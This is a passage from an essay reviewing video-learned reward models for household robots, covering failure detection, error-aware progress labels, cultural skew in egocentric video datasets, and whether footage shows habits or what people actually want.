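The test videos came from RoboArena, along with human evaluators' scores. Tian and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same task and checked whether each model rated higher the attempt the evaluator had scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking things up and placing them. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s, in percent, for pouring and for turning objects round, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

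Some of the disagreement may come from the method. Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over all the frames of an attempt, which could favour attempts that took longer. The method is less likely to explain their individual examples. They told a two-armed robot to lift a lid and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another video, the robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

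These results are only indirect evidence about a reward learned from video of people's kitchens, but there is little reason to expect such a reward to do better. A collision matters to the people who own the bowl, but unless the training data includes collisions with low scores, nothing teaches a model that learns "closer to the end is better" to penalise them.

Another possible explanation is that video doesn't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that human evaluators could judge the attempts without feeling the forces either. This is convincing for spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but less so for a scrape that a person standing beside the robot could hear. Another suggestion is to lower the reward when the model is uncertain, as PROGRESSOR does. Tian and colleagues answer that a developer can't learn from successful examples alone how often a model rewards a failure.

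### Do the models need to see more failures?

Tian and colleagues tested whether prompting could help GVL recognize failures, since vision-language models have already been trained on many examples of accidents from the web. They first added written descriptions of common failures to the prompt, such as a robot that grasps the right object but doesn't let go, which made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but didn't help with tool use.

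The largest gains came from failure videos with a score for every moment. No such scores existed, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human evaluator about which attempt was better. With these examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by about 10% even for pouring and tool use. When the robot dropped a wiper partway through one video, only this version of GVL sharply reduced the reward. The examples were chosen to match the test tasks, so the gains might be smaller for an unfamiliar chore.

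Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, think instead that the wording of the request misleads the model, because a model that is told what the robot was supposed to do tends to treat the attempt as a success. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that scored how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so any vigorous movement counted as progress.

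Their remedy uses two separate calls to the model. The first describes what happens in the video without seeing the instruction. The second reads the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. Because the first call doesn't see the instruction, its description sometimes left out the object that mattered. Memmel and colleagues therefore give it a list of objects in the scene, without indicating which ones are relevant.

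They tested the method on 54 recordings they had collected, half of them failures. Its ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with Gemini 3 Flash. Robometer scored 0.56, RoboReward 0.43, GVL 0.27 and TOPReward 0.24. The method did better still with newer models. On the test that Robometer's developers built, it scored 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

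It also worked as a reward. A robot told to put the fruit in a bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of practice with the new reward, it succeeded every time. After practice with TOPReward, which gave high scores to the ice cream cone as well, the robot succeeded 5% of the time.

This weakens the argument that good reward models must train on large collections of robot failures, at least where failure means picking up the wrong thing or leaving the job undone. It is weaker evidence about collisions and spills, because Memmel and colleagues mostly tested whether the model could rank successful attempts above poor or failed ones. They acknowledge that the scores can't reflect details the description leaves out, and it may leave out a lid brushing against a bowl. The vision-language model also writes its own definition of success, so what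 the people in a particular kitchen considered a good job doesn't directly affect the score.

### Comparisons, invented failures and marked errors

Developers who train on failures have to decide what number to give them. Elapsed time is useless as a label for an attempt that made no progress, so Liang and colleagues also train Robometer on comparisons. Together with failed recordings, these comparisons roughly doubled its score at ranking attempts. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps time labels for successful recordings and also trains on comparisons between moments that get no time label.

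Real failures are hard to collect, so many developers alter successful recordings instead, as in RoboReward and Robometer. Zhang and colleagues caution that these artificial failures must be physically plausible. For example, a reversed video of someone chopping an onion shows the slices rejoining. A model can learn to give that video a low score because onion slices don't rejoin, without learning anything about bad chopping. A robot trained on the model's scores may then find failures that look natural and score well.

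Another option is to record real mistakes and mark when they happen. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ReSTEP from 3,156 recordings of a robot, nearly 16 hours in total. The robot either turns parcels over to expose their labels or scans medicine bottles and puts them away. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the exact frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The dataset includes 263 recordings with mistakes.

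Wang and colleagues use these marks to compute a progress label that can fall. Within a stage the label rises steadily. During an error it falls as fast as it had been rising, though never below zero, and afterwards it rises more steeply so as to reach the right level by the end of the stage. Take a stage of 100 frames that should bring the label from 0 to 0.40, with an error from frame 50 to frame 70:

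| Frame | Label without the error | Label with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

This is a clear improvement on a label that rises throughout, but the designers still invented the size of the fall. Within a stage, it depends on how long the error lasts, not how serious it is. Dropping a bottle and recovering it within a second lowers the label less than three seconds of harmless fumbling does.

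The REMORA model keeps a running memory of the camera footage and estimates how likely each level of progress is. If several levels look plausible, it picks the one closest to its previous estimate. This stops the estimate from jumping between two stages that look alike, while still letting it fall after a mistake. On the bottle task, this rule cut REMORA's average error from 0.060 to 0.033.

REMORA was clearly more accurate on parcels than SARM, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels. Its average error was 0.011, against 0.018 for SARM, but only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake. The bottle task is the better test of how well the models track mistakes, because 25 of its 120 test recordings contained one. On that task, REMORA's average error was only slightly lower, at 0.033 against 0.035, and SARM was better at ordering moments by progress. REMORA's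 estimates were much smoother on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues also had to replace GVL's test of chronological order, because it would lower a model's score when its estimates correctly fell after a setback. They compared the estimates with the error-aware labels instead.

ReSTEP covers two tasks and one type of robot, and every recording in it ends in success. A model can therefore learn from it to recognize mistakes that are corrected, but not those that are never corrected, such as a dropped bottle left on the floor. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained a robot with REMORA's estimates. The household video collections that VIP and PROGRESSOR learned from have no comparable set of labeled errors. To create one, someone would first have to decide which of the things people do in their own kitchens count as mistakes.

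## Whose ways of living are recorded, and does the skew reach the reward?

Some people rinse the suds off a washed plate, and others leave them on while it drains. Each group may think the other hasn't finished. A reward learned mostly from footage of one group's kitchens could score the other group's work lower.

### Who is in the collections

| Collection | People | Where | What they mostly do on camera |
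|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 931 | 74 cities in nine countries | Daily life, much of it at home |
| EPIC-KITCHENS | 37 | Four Western cities | Kitchen work |
| Charades | 267 | Three continents; about 73% of videos from the US, Canada and Britain | Short household scenes, acted from scripts |
| HubEgo-100K | 12,227 | Not released | Skilled work, with 83% of hours in workplace settings |

Ego4D has the widest known spread, with nine countries that include India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Colombia and Rwanda as well as the US, Britain and Italy. Grauman and colleagues report that 45% of the camera wearers are female and 96 are over 50, but they have demographic details for only 64% of participants. Some teams looked for bakers, carpenters and mechanics because their work is visually interesting.

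Grauman and colleagues also list the biases they know of. The camera wearers mostly live in cities or college towns. Because of the pandemic, the recordings contain a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts at home. Camera batteries run out, so the recordings are weighted towards the active parts of a person's day. The teams took their list of target activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time, although participants chose what to film.

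The published demographics cover age, gender, country and occupation, but not disability. Someone who cooks sitting down or with one hand may do things in an order that rarely appears in the footage, and a household robot could help that person more than most people.

In *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) analysed 549 scripts of popular films to decide which objects and actions should represent ordinary home life in Charades. They picked 40 objects and 30 actions for the crowd workers' scenes, so a household object that films rarely mention had little chance of being included, however common it is in real homes. They avoided YouTube because a search for something like "opening a refrigerator" returns entertaining, atypical videos, since people have little reason to upload boring ones. HowTo100M probably has the same problem, because most people in it are showing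 strangers how to do something.

HubEgo-100K has thirteen times as many contributors as Ego4D, but Amirian and colleagues did not release the contributors' ages, genders or locations. Apple devices, which many people can't afford, recorded 95% of the hours. This is weak evidence that the contributors skew wealthy, since the recording app may have worked better on those devices.

The August 2026 survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* warns that models pretrained on "Western, kitchen-heavy, English-narrated" video may do worse in other cultures, but it does not measure this risk. The description fits EPIC-KITCHENS well but Ego4D less well, because six of Ego4D's nine countries lie outside Europe and North America, though a count of countries doesn't show how many hours came from each. Annotators at two sites in Africa wrote the English descriptions for all of Ego4D's video, including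 kitchens in Japan and Italy.

### Does the recording boom remove the skew?

The new footage from India and China comes from places the older collections barely covered, but much of it shows people at work. Shoba Kirubakaran's recordings in Karur show how she packs aprons but not how she cooks or washes up at home. If a developer pooled Build AI's Egocentric-100K with Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS and sampled every hour equally, about 96% of the training video would be Egocentric-100K's footage of manual labour.

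People also follow different standards at work than at home. HubEgo-100K includes 317 hours of video from commercial laundries, where people presumably fold for speed and uniform stacks. A folding reward learned from this footage might give a low score to a jumper folded to fit a particular drawer.

A small share can still be a large amount, however. Households supply only 17% of the hours in HubEgo-100K, but that comes to about 1,760 hours, more than seventeen times the whole of EPIC-KITCHENS. A developer who picks out the household clips therefore has more to work with than before. (Dishes are still scarce, at 60 hours, while sewing has more than 1,000.)

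Some of the people now filming for money record their own chores, such as the woman in Chennai who works for Objectways, so the footage includes homes as well as factories. But the Chinese platform that 易 tried rejects clips with irregular movements, and a reviewer may well think a way of doing a chore is irregular if they don't recognise it. The boom probably makes the footage less Western and more industrial, but it is hard to say by how much because neither Hub Labs nor Build AI publishes the countries its recordings come from.

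### How a common habit could become a higher score

One way the skew reaches the reward is through the finished states in the footage. VIP takes the last frame of an excerpt as the goal, and progress models give the end of a clip a label of 1. If nearly every clip of someone making a bed ends with pillows on a mattress, the reward model won't score a bedroll folded away in a cupboard as finished, even though that is how the chore ends in some homes. A goal photograph from the household removes part of the problem, but the encoder that measures the distance to it still learned from other people's rooms, and a reward model that takes its goal as a sentence doesn't use a photograph.

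The order of steps matters too, because progress labels follow the order in which the people on film did things. Many Indian cooks finish a dal by pouring hot spiced oil over it. A model trained on footage in which people heat oil at the start of cooking could take a pan of hot oil as a sign that the cook has barely begun, even when the dal is nearly finished.

The last way the skew can reach the reward is through words. Ego4D's descriptions contain 1,772 different verbs, and Grauman and colleagues expect them to lean towards the annotators' local word choices. Verghese and Atkeson found their microwave clips by searching such descriptions. If annotators write "rinse" when they see someone washing plates in a basin, a search for "wash" will miss that person. Vision-language models add their own errors. *MARVL* (2026), which proposes a reward method for robot arms, lists frequent misreading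 of task instructions among the weaknesses of existing rewards from these models. An instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" leaves plenty of room for misreading, although the paper's finding is not about culture.

### An illustration: washing up in a basin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a progress model on 100 clips of people washing up. In 90 of them, people soak the plates, then scrub them under a running tap. In the other 10, people wash the plates in a basin of soapy water. Plates under suds appear near the start of the tap clips, where their average progress label is 0.1, and through the middle of the basin clips, where it is 0.6.

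If every clip supplies the same number of these frames, a model that sees one image at a time will tend to give plates under suds the average label:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

Two robots now wash identical plates in the same time, and both finish with clean plates in the rack. The model scores five images of each:

| Work actually done | Estimate with the tap | Estimate with the basin |
|---|---|---|
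| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **3.00** | **1.65** |

If the reward at each step is the estimate itself, using the basin earns 55% of the reward for using the tap. A robot that practises with this reward will come to favour the tap, even in a house where water is scarce. A penalty for uncertainty, like the one in PROGRESSOR, could widen the gap, because models' estimates are often more uncertain for scenes that are rare in their training data.

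The annotators' wording could also widen the skew. If they described half of the basin clips as rinsing and the developer's search missed those clips, the estimate for plates under suds would fall from 0.15 to about 0.13.

The gap almost disappears if the reward is the change in the estimate from one image to the next, as in VIP. Without discounting, both robots then earn 0.8 in total. With a discount factor of 0.98, the tap robot earns about 0.78 and the basin robot about 0.75. So the same skewed model can distort training badly or hardly at all, depending on a reward formula that the designers chose for other reasons.

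The example also gives the model less information than some real systems receive. A model that receives earlier frames could detect that someone has been scrubbing for several minutes, and would then be less likely to confuse washing with soaking.

### What the evidence shows

No published test seems to have checked whether a robot reward learned from video scores people's methods differently by culture or demographic group. Memmel and colleagues say that their method generalises across tasks, robot bodies and language, but this claim doesn't cover differences between households. A direct test would be cheap, since it would only require filming the same chore done in two ways in one kitchen, with the same result, and comparing the scores.

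*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested for a related problem in a simulated arm that handled blocks with photographs of faces on them. The arm used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to follow commands. In one trial, it was told to "pack the criminal block in the brown box" and packed a Black man's photograph first and a White man's second, though neither photograph could show that anyone was a criminal. Hundt and colleagues found that, across the whole audit, the arm acted out stereotypes about race and gender. However, the arm had no learned reward, and a robot washing up rarely has to choose between faces. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) also tests robot agents for visual bias, but not the rewards that might train them.

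The closest evidence about rewards comes from image generators, so it is only an analogy. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that developers use to judge image quality. They started with an image of, say, an Asian woman working as a doctor, and a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. To raise the reward model's score, they then adjusted the random noise from which the generator makes the picture. With the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the images that had shown a non-White person ended up showing a White one. The figure was 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that had shown a White person overwhelmingly still did.

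These percentages may be somewhat off, because Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to classify race, and HPS is itself a modified CLIP. Another of their results is more relevant to the dishes. The reward models tended to score male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the US, and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. A score meant to measure quality was partly measuring how typical the picture was. The effect was weaker in images that also showed uniforms and surroundings, which suggests that a busy kitchen scene might weaken a bias about who is in it, but not necessarily a bias about how the work is done, since the basin is part of the scene.

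In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced a gender skew from people's choices to generated video. They used 42 verbs, including "cook", "clean", "wash" and "sweep". In one dataset of choices between pairs of images, annotators favoured images of men for 18 of the 26 verbs with enough data. The reward model trained on that dataset, HPSv2.0, strongly favoured men. In another dataset, annotators favoured women for 11 of 18 verbs, and the reward model trained on it, PickScore, slightly favoured women.

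Cai and colleagues then used each reward model to tune a video generator, and prompted it with text that named an ethnicity but no gender. Men appeared in about 90% of the videos before tuning, in 96% after tuning with HPSv2.0, and in 69% after tuning with PickScore. The direction of the skew carried over from the annotators to the reward and then to the videos.

The pattern was different for ethnicity. White people were the most preferred group in both datasets, but the reward models gave the seven ethnic groups nearly equal scores. When Cai and colleagues converted the scores into shares, every group was within about four percentage points of an equal share. This is hard to reconcile with the 89.2% that Abdel Magid and colleagues found for HPS, though the two teams used different images and converting scores into shares tends to flatten differences. Still, a skew in the data may not reach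 the reward at full strength, so the reward's skew has to be measured for each model.

Findings on reward models for text give a reason not to assume which groups a skew will favor. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven such models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The best-matched groups were largely the same across models, and the closest matches were people from the American South with less formal education.

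*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the culturally appropriate answer from four options, for ten cultures. The best model averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic, but did better in Thai than in English. Most of the models also relied on surface cues, such as an explicit mention of the culture.

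In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that models with higher scores on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes. So Robometer's good results at ranking robot attempts are no evidence that it treats different households' methods alike.

### Do rewards about objects carry any culture?

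Pictures of doctors and opinions about politics have little in common with opening a drawer. A roboticist could fairly object that a drawer is open or shut no matter who opens it, and that a reward for opening one doesn't reflect anyone's way of life.

This is right for tasks where the object's mechanism allows only one way to do the job and one way to finish it, such as opening a drawer, pressing a switch or putting a plug in a socket. The remaining skew in these tasks is in which furniture was recorded. If Verghese and Atkeson's motion model had been trained only on hinged cupboards, it might predict that a sliding door will swing outwards. A robot that correctly slid the door at 60 degrees to the predicted direction would then receive half the reward it should.

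More variety can deal with much of that. Amirian and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used hand-held grippers to collect demonstrations of pouring water. A policy trained in one environment scored 0.14 in new places, while one trained in sixteen scored 0.74. The experiment tested policies, and a reward might need more or fewer environments. But it suggests that a developer may not need recordings from every kind of kitchen to cover a simple physical skill.

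The objection is much weaker for cleaning, folding, tidying, cooking and laying a table. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same kitchen is tidy, or agree that the plates are clean but have washed them in ways that look quite different on camera. Pouring is in between. The physical skill is the same everywhere, but a host in China may stop when a teacup is about seven-tenths full, out of politeness, and a model that treats a full cup as the goal would count the job as unfinished.

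Most published robot tests use tasks where the objection is strong, but household robots will also have to do many tasks where it is not.

### Reweighting, local training and wider recruitment

The simplest remedy is to count the rare clips more often. In the washing-up example, a developer could count each basin clip nine times to give the two methods equal weight. The estimate for plates under suds would rise to 0.35 and the basin's total to 2.25, still well short of the tap's 3.00. The same image means "just started" in some clips and "well under way" in others, and changing the weights only moves the estimate between the two. A model trained on the same ten kitchens nine times over may also memorise them.

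Reweighting also requires labels. Ego4D lacks demographic details for about a third of its wearers, and HubEgo-100K has none, partly because Hub Labs removed locations to protect contributors. Country is also a poor proxy for method, since giving more weight to Indian homes would also give more weight to clips of Indians washing up under taps.

A neutral reward may not undo a skew already present in the model it trains. Cai and colleagues argue that such a reward would leave their video generator's preference for men in place, so they trained a reward on 2.94 million pairs in which the picture of a woman was always preferred. The share of videos showing men fell from 90% to 65%. A robot could have a similar problem if its starting policy came from people who use taps, because it would rarely try a basin and a neutral reward would have few basin attempts to score.

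Further training on local footage works better in the example. A model adapted to clips of basin washing alone would estimate 0.6 for plates under suds, and the basin's total would be 3.00. For real systems this might take a few dozen recordings, or a handful of example clips in the prompt, as GVL allows. (Whether a robot ought to follow local practice is a separate question.)

Telling a model whose standards to apply looks less promising. Yang found no evidence that prompts could steer text reward models towards a particular group's views. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more success by training a model to write out culturally specific criteria before it judged an answer. Memmel and colleagues' method works entirely through prompts, so a householder could add her own description of a finished job. That would help with disagreements about what counts as finished, but she might not think to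 describe the stages in between, such as the plates being under water for most of the job.

The main argument for recruiting more widely is that neither reweighting nor a better prompt can supply a method that nobody filmed. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Amirian and colleagues note that no controlled study of pretraining on first-person video has varied the number of people while holding the hours fixed. They also cite a robot study in which 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill produced a worse policy than 200 from one experienced operator, so variety can make a policy worse when the dataset is small.

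Companies would spend their recruiting money better by choosing contributors for how they do everyday tasks than for their nationality. A company could look for people who wash up in basins, cook at floor level or work with one hand, and label each clip with the method used. Developers could then check whether the reward scores the methods alike. A label such as "basin" also reveals far less about a contributor than the name of her town.

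## Does the footage show what people want, or only what they usually do?

A label such as "basin" would record how somebody washes dishes, but not whether she prefers it that way. She may have chosen the basin to save on her water bill, or she may have grown up in a house with one and never considered anything else, and the two cases can look identical on video. If a robot changed the method, she would object in the first case but might be pleased in the second.

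### Intention and habit

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. If you ask a man why he is running the tap, he may say that he wants the water hot. If he says that he hadn't noticed it was on, he rejects the question, and leaving it on was not intentional. If he says "no particular reason", he doesn't reject the question, because people can act intentionally without much of a purpose.

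Anscombe pointed out that an action can be intentional under one description but not under another. A man who runs the hot tap to wash the plates also empties the hot-water tank, but he only means to wash the plates.

Another of her examples applies closely to household video. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the list says butter and he picks up margarine, he has made a mistake, but the detective's record is correct. Video is like the detective's record, so a reward model could learn from it with perfect accuracy and still lead a robot to buy margarine when the man wanted butter.

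Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, describe habits as automated responses that people learn through repetition and that features of the setting then trigger. Walking into the kitchen in the morning, for instance, may be enough to start somebody filling the kettle. She probably wanted tea the first few hundred times, but on a common account the act is a habit if she would do it even on a day when she didn't want any. *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, which draws on studies of diet and exercise, reports that people tend to follow a habit when it conflicts with what they intend. A recording of such a conflict would show only the habitual act, with no sign that the person had intended something else.

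### The devaluation test

Psychologists distinguish wanting from habit by removing the reason for an act and watching whether it continues. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that the rats no longer wanted them. They then gave the lever back but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing it. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. The rats pressed less, but Adams reported the following year that rats with five times as much practice went on pressing much as before.

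In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers who had practised pressing a button for a snack over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of it, whereas volunteers with one day's practice cut back. However, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) caution in *What is habit and how can it be used* that this persistence, which is common in laboratory animals, does not replicate reliably in people.

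Some of the best evidence that people can act from habit against their preferences comes from a 2011 study of popcorn eating. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave filmgoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind as of the fresh, even though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. A reward model trained on video from the cinema would have learned to reward eating stale popcorn, mistaking the habit for a preference.

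The test works by changing what a person wants while keeping the setting the same. Ordinary footage rarely includes such a change and almost never labels it. But a developer who recruits participants could arrange one cheaply. For example, she could film people who rinse jars before recycling them, tell them that the recycling plant now washes the jars, and see who keeps rinsing. Nobody seems to have published a test like this for a reward model.

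### How much of daily life is habitual?

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. They counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it nearly every day and usually in the same place. By this measure, habits made up 35% of the entries in a study of 70 students and 43% in a study of 209. During habitual acts, the students were thinking about something else 60% of the time in the smaller study and 51% in the larger one. For acts that were neither frequent nor tied to a place, the figures were 29% and 36%.

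This definition measures repetition, so a student who brushes her teeth every morning because she cares a great deal about them counts as acting from habit. Wood and colleagues also suggest that people may think more about what they are doing when others are there to judge it. If a head camera has the same effect, footage from recruited participants may show more deliberate behaviour than their lives off camera.

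Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked about habit and intention separately. They messaged 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, people reported what they were doing, whether habit had triggered it, whether they were doing it automatically, and whether they had intended it. Habit had triggered 65% of the behaviours, people carried out 88% at least partly by habit, and 76% matched an intention.

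The overlap is the strongest argument against the worry that footage shows only habit. The figures in the table were reported by Silicon Canals, except the last cell, which is calculated from the other three.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggered by habit** | 46% | 17% |
| **Not triggered by habit** | 30% | about 7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the habitual behaviours were things people also meant to do, so a robot that learned their habits would serve their aims most of the time. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) interprets the 46% of behaviours that were both habitual and intended as a sign that people form habits that support their goals, and that they often disrupt habits that don't.

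That is a reasonable account of how habits form, but the 46% is weak evidence for it. Habit and intention are both so common that they would coincide in about 48% of cases (0.63 × 0.76) even if they were unrelated. If anything, habitual behaviours were slightly less likely to be intended. People intended about 73% of the behaviours that habit had triggered, compared with 81% of those it had not.

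A bigger difficulty in applying these figures to video is that people in the survey described whole activities. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) lists employment, eating and commuting among them, and says that a little under a fifth involved housework or childcare. Someone who answers that she is washing up, and that she planned to, has not said whether she planned to leave the tap running. A reward model for washing up scores frames that are often less than a second apart, and most of what changes between them is how she does it. Habit is most common in how people do things, although the 88% is a loose figure that includes any act with some automatic part. According to Silicon Canals, Rebar and colleagues suspect that their survey missed the smallest habits, such as flicking a light switch.

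People answering the survey may also credit themselves with intentions they didn't have, or answer based on a general plan they made long ago. But even if the survey's figures are exactly right, they support using footage to learn which results people want much more strongly than using it to learn how people want the work done.

### What the last-frame rule assumes

VIP treats the last frame of any excerpt as the goal, so whatever a person ended up doing counts as what they were trying to do, even if they were interrupted or made a mistake. If the phone rings while a woman is slicing a carrot, and the excerpt stops as she walks away, the half-sliced carrot counts as her goal. Similarly, if a man goes to the pantry and forgets why, and the excerpt stops when he returns to the kitchen, being there empty-handed counts as his goal.

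Ma and colleagues can reasonably reply that these goals needn't be what anyone in the footage wanted. VIP learns roughly how many steps separate two images, and an engineer later supplies a photograph of the desired result. The half-sliced carrot was a few seconds away from the whole one, whatever the woman intended. An interrupted act is therefore fairly harmless in VIP's training data, provided the engineer chooses the photograph carefully.

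A shared habit can do more damage, at least to a model that learns what "finished" means from the clips. Suppose the people filmed washing up all end by hanging the tea towel over the oven door, mostly out of habit, and this takes the last 40 frames of a 200-frame clip. If elapsed time is the progress label, the moment when every plate is clean and put away gets 160/200, or 0.80. A robot that stops there loses a fifth of the credit, even though it has done everything anybody wanted.

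Verghese and Atkeson's model predicts how objects will move next, without relying on goals. It is trained to minimize squared error, which pulls its predictions towards the average movement in the clips. A habit that everyone shares shifts that average exactly as a shared wish would, so "how objects tend to move" is a better description of what the model has learned than "preferences".

### Paying a robot to put things together

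A reward from 2021 uses habits of another kind. Nagarajan and Grauman (2021), in *Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video*, wanted simulated robots to learn that a pan belongs on the stove before anyone turns the stove on. They ran software over 55 hours of EPIC-KITCHENS to find the objects that people's hands were touching in each frame. For a movable object a and another object b, they then computed a compatibility score:

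φ(a, b) = S(a, b) / Σₖ S(a, k)

S(a, b) is the share of frames in which people handled a and b together, summed over all the clips. The denominator adds up these values for everything people handled with a, so the score is the fraction of a's pairings that involve b.

The first time the simulated robot does something to an object b, such as turning on a tap, it gets a reward of φ(a, b) for every object a that it is holding or has put down within half a metre of b. It gets a larger reward for turning on a tap when there is a dirty plate in the sink than when the sink is empty.

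The extra reward helped with tasks that needed several steps. The robot put an object in the sink and turned on the tap in 53% of attempts, compared with 35% when it had only a reward for completing the task. The rates were 12% and 0% for putting something away in a drawer. The extra reward made no real difference for throwing something in the bin (13% and 14%).

Nagarajan and Grauman stress that their score captures which objects people use together, which is more informative than which objects sit near each other. Knives and spoons share a drawer, but a spoon doesn't help anyone use a knife. When they replaced the score with one based on objects appearing together in still images, success on the drawer task fell from 12% to 2%. But success at putting food in the fridge rose from 26% to 33%, presumably because the robot mostly needs to know what people usually keep there.

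Using two objects together is better evidence of purpose than having them near each other, but the score still measures only how often this happens, not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the footage often scroll on their phones while holding a pan. If a pan is the other object in 60% of the cases where a phone is used with something else, φ(phone, pan) is 0.6. A knife is used with dozens of foods, so φ(knife, tomato) might be only 0.1. The robot would get six times the reward for picking up a pan with a phone beside it as for picking up a tomato with a knife beside it. Because the score divides by each object's own total, an object that people rarely use with others can get a high score from a single habit.

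In this system the phone would do little harm, because the designers define a goal for each task. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can also earn the extra reward for each kind of interaction only once, so it can't keep collecting points by handling phones and pans. This seems a sensible way to use habits, since they guide where the robot looks first while a person chooses its goal.

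### Slips, workarounds and performances

A man making breakfast puts the cereal in the fridge and the milk in the cupboard, but he wanted the reverse. The last-frame rule would record milk in the cupboard as a goal, but one such slip among thousands of clips hardly matters, since most milk goes in the fridge. Slips caused by habit, such as putting sugar in the tea of a guest who doesn't take it, do matter because they all favor the habitual action.

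Workarounds are harder to interpret because the person has a good reason that the camera can't see. Suppose a kitchen drawer sticks, and its owner has to lift the front as she pulls. She wants the drawer open but would rather not lift it. A motion reward trained on her clips might predict a movement 45 degrees upwards, and a robot that pulled a drawer that doesn't stick straight out would then earn only 0.71 of the full score for each point. The same reward would be useful in her own kitchen, where the drawer won't open without lifting. If somebody then fixes the drawer and she keeps lifting it for a month, the clips from that month will look just like the earlier ones, even though she no longer needs to lift.

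Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur, acts intentionally by Anscombe's definition because she can say why she is packing them. She presumably does it for the wage. The factory decides how she should fold an apron and how fast, and a reward model trained on the recordings would learn the factory's standard. This may suit a robot on a packing line, but it doesn't show how she would fold an apron for herself. Orders can also distort footage from homes. A teenager told to wash up may mainly want to be allowed to leave, and so leave the worst pan to soak. A model trained on enough of this footage would learn that the job is finished at that point.

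Scripted scenes have the opposite problem. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) needed video of people with known goals, which they note that collections such as Ego4D don't provide. So they wrote 165 scripts, which 348 people acted out while wearing smart glasses. In one, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin and has a different kind of object in front of them. The scripted goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. The researchers know this goal because they wrote it, but the participant may not have cared about it. A reward model would learn the scriptwriters' idea of what somebody at a recycling bin wants, which could be a good guess. The same is true of the scenes that crowd workers acted for Charades.

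Finally, some people clean for an audience. Someone who wants viewers on YouTube may start with a kitchen that is nearly clean and leave out the grease behind the cooker. A reward learned from her videos would favour cleaning that shows up well on camera. But performing can also make a person's aim easier to see. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2016 that people asked to demonstrate a simple grid game chose different routes from people who were just playing it, and that their routes revealed more about which squares were good and bad. A careful tutorial may therefore be better evidence of what a job involves than a candid recording of a distracted expert, though it is probably worse evidence of how clean people want their kitchens to be.

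### Inferring aims from movement

People read one another's intentions from behaviour all the time, and programs can do some of this too. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed volunteers animations of a figure moving past obstacles, with three marked places it might be heading for. The volunteers rated how likely each place was to be its goal. A model that assumed the figure usually moved efficiently towards its goal gave ratings close to theirs. It used Bayes' rule:

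P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

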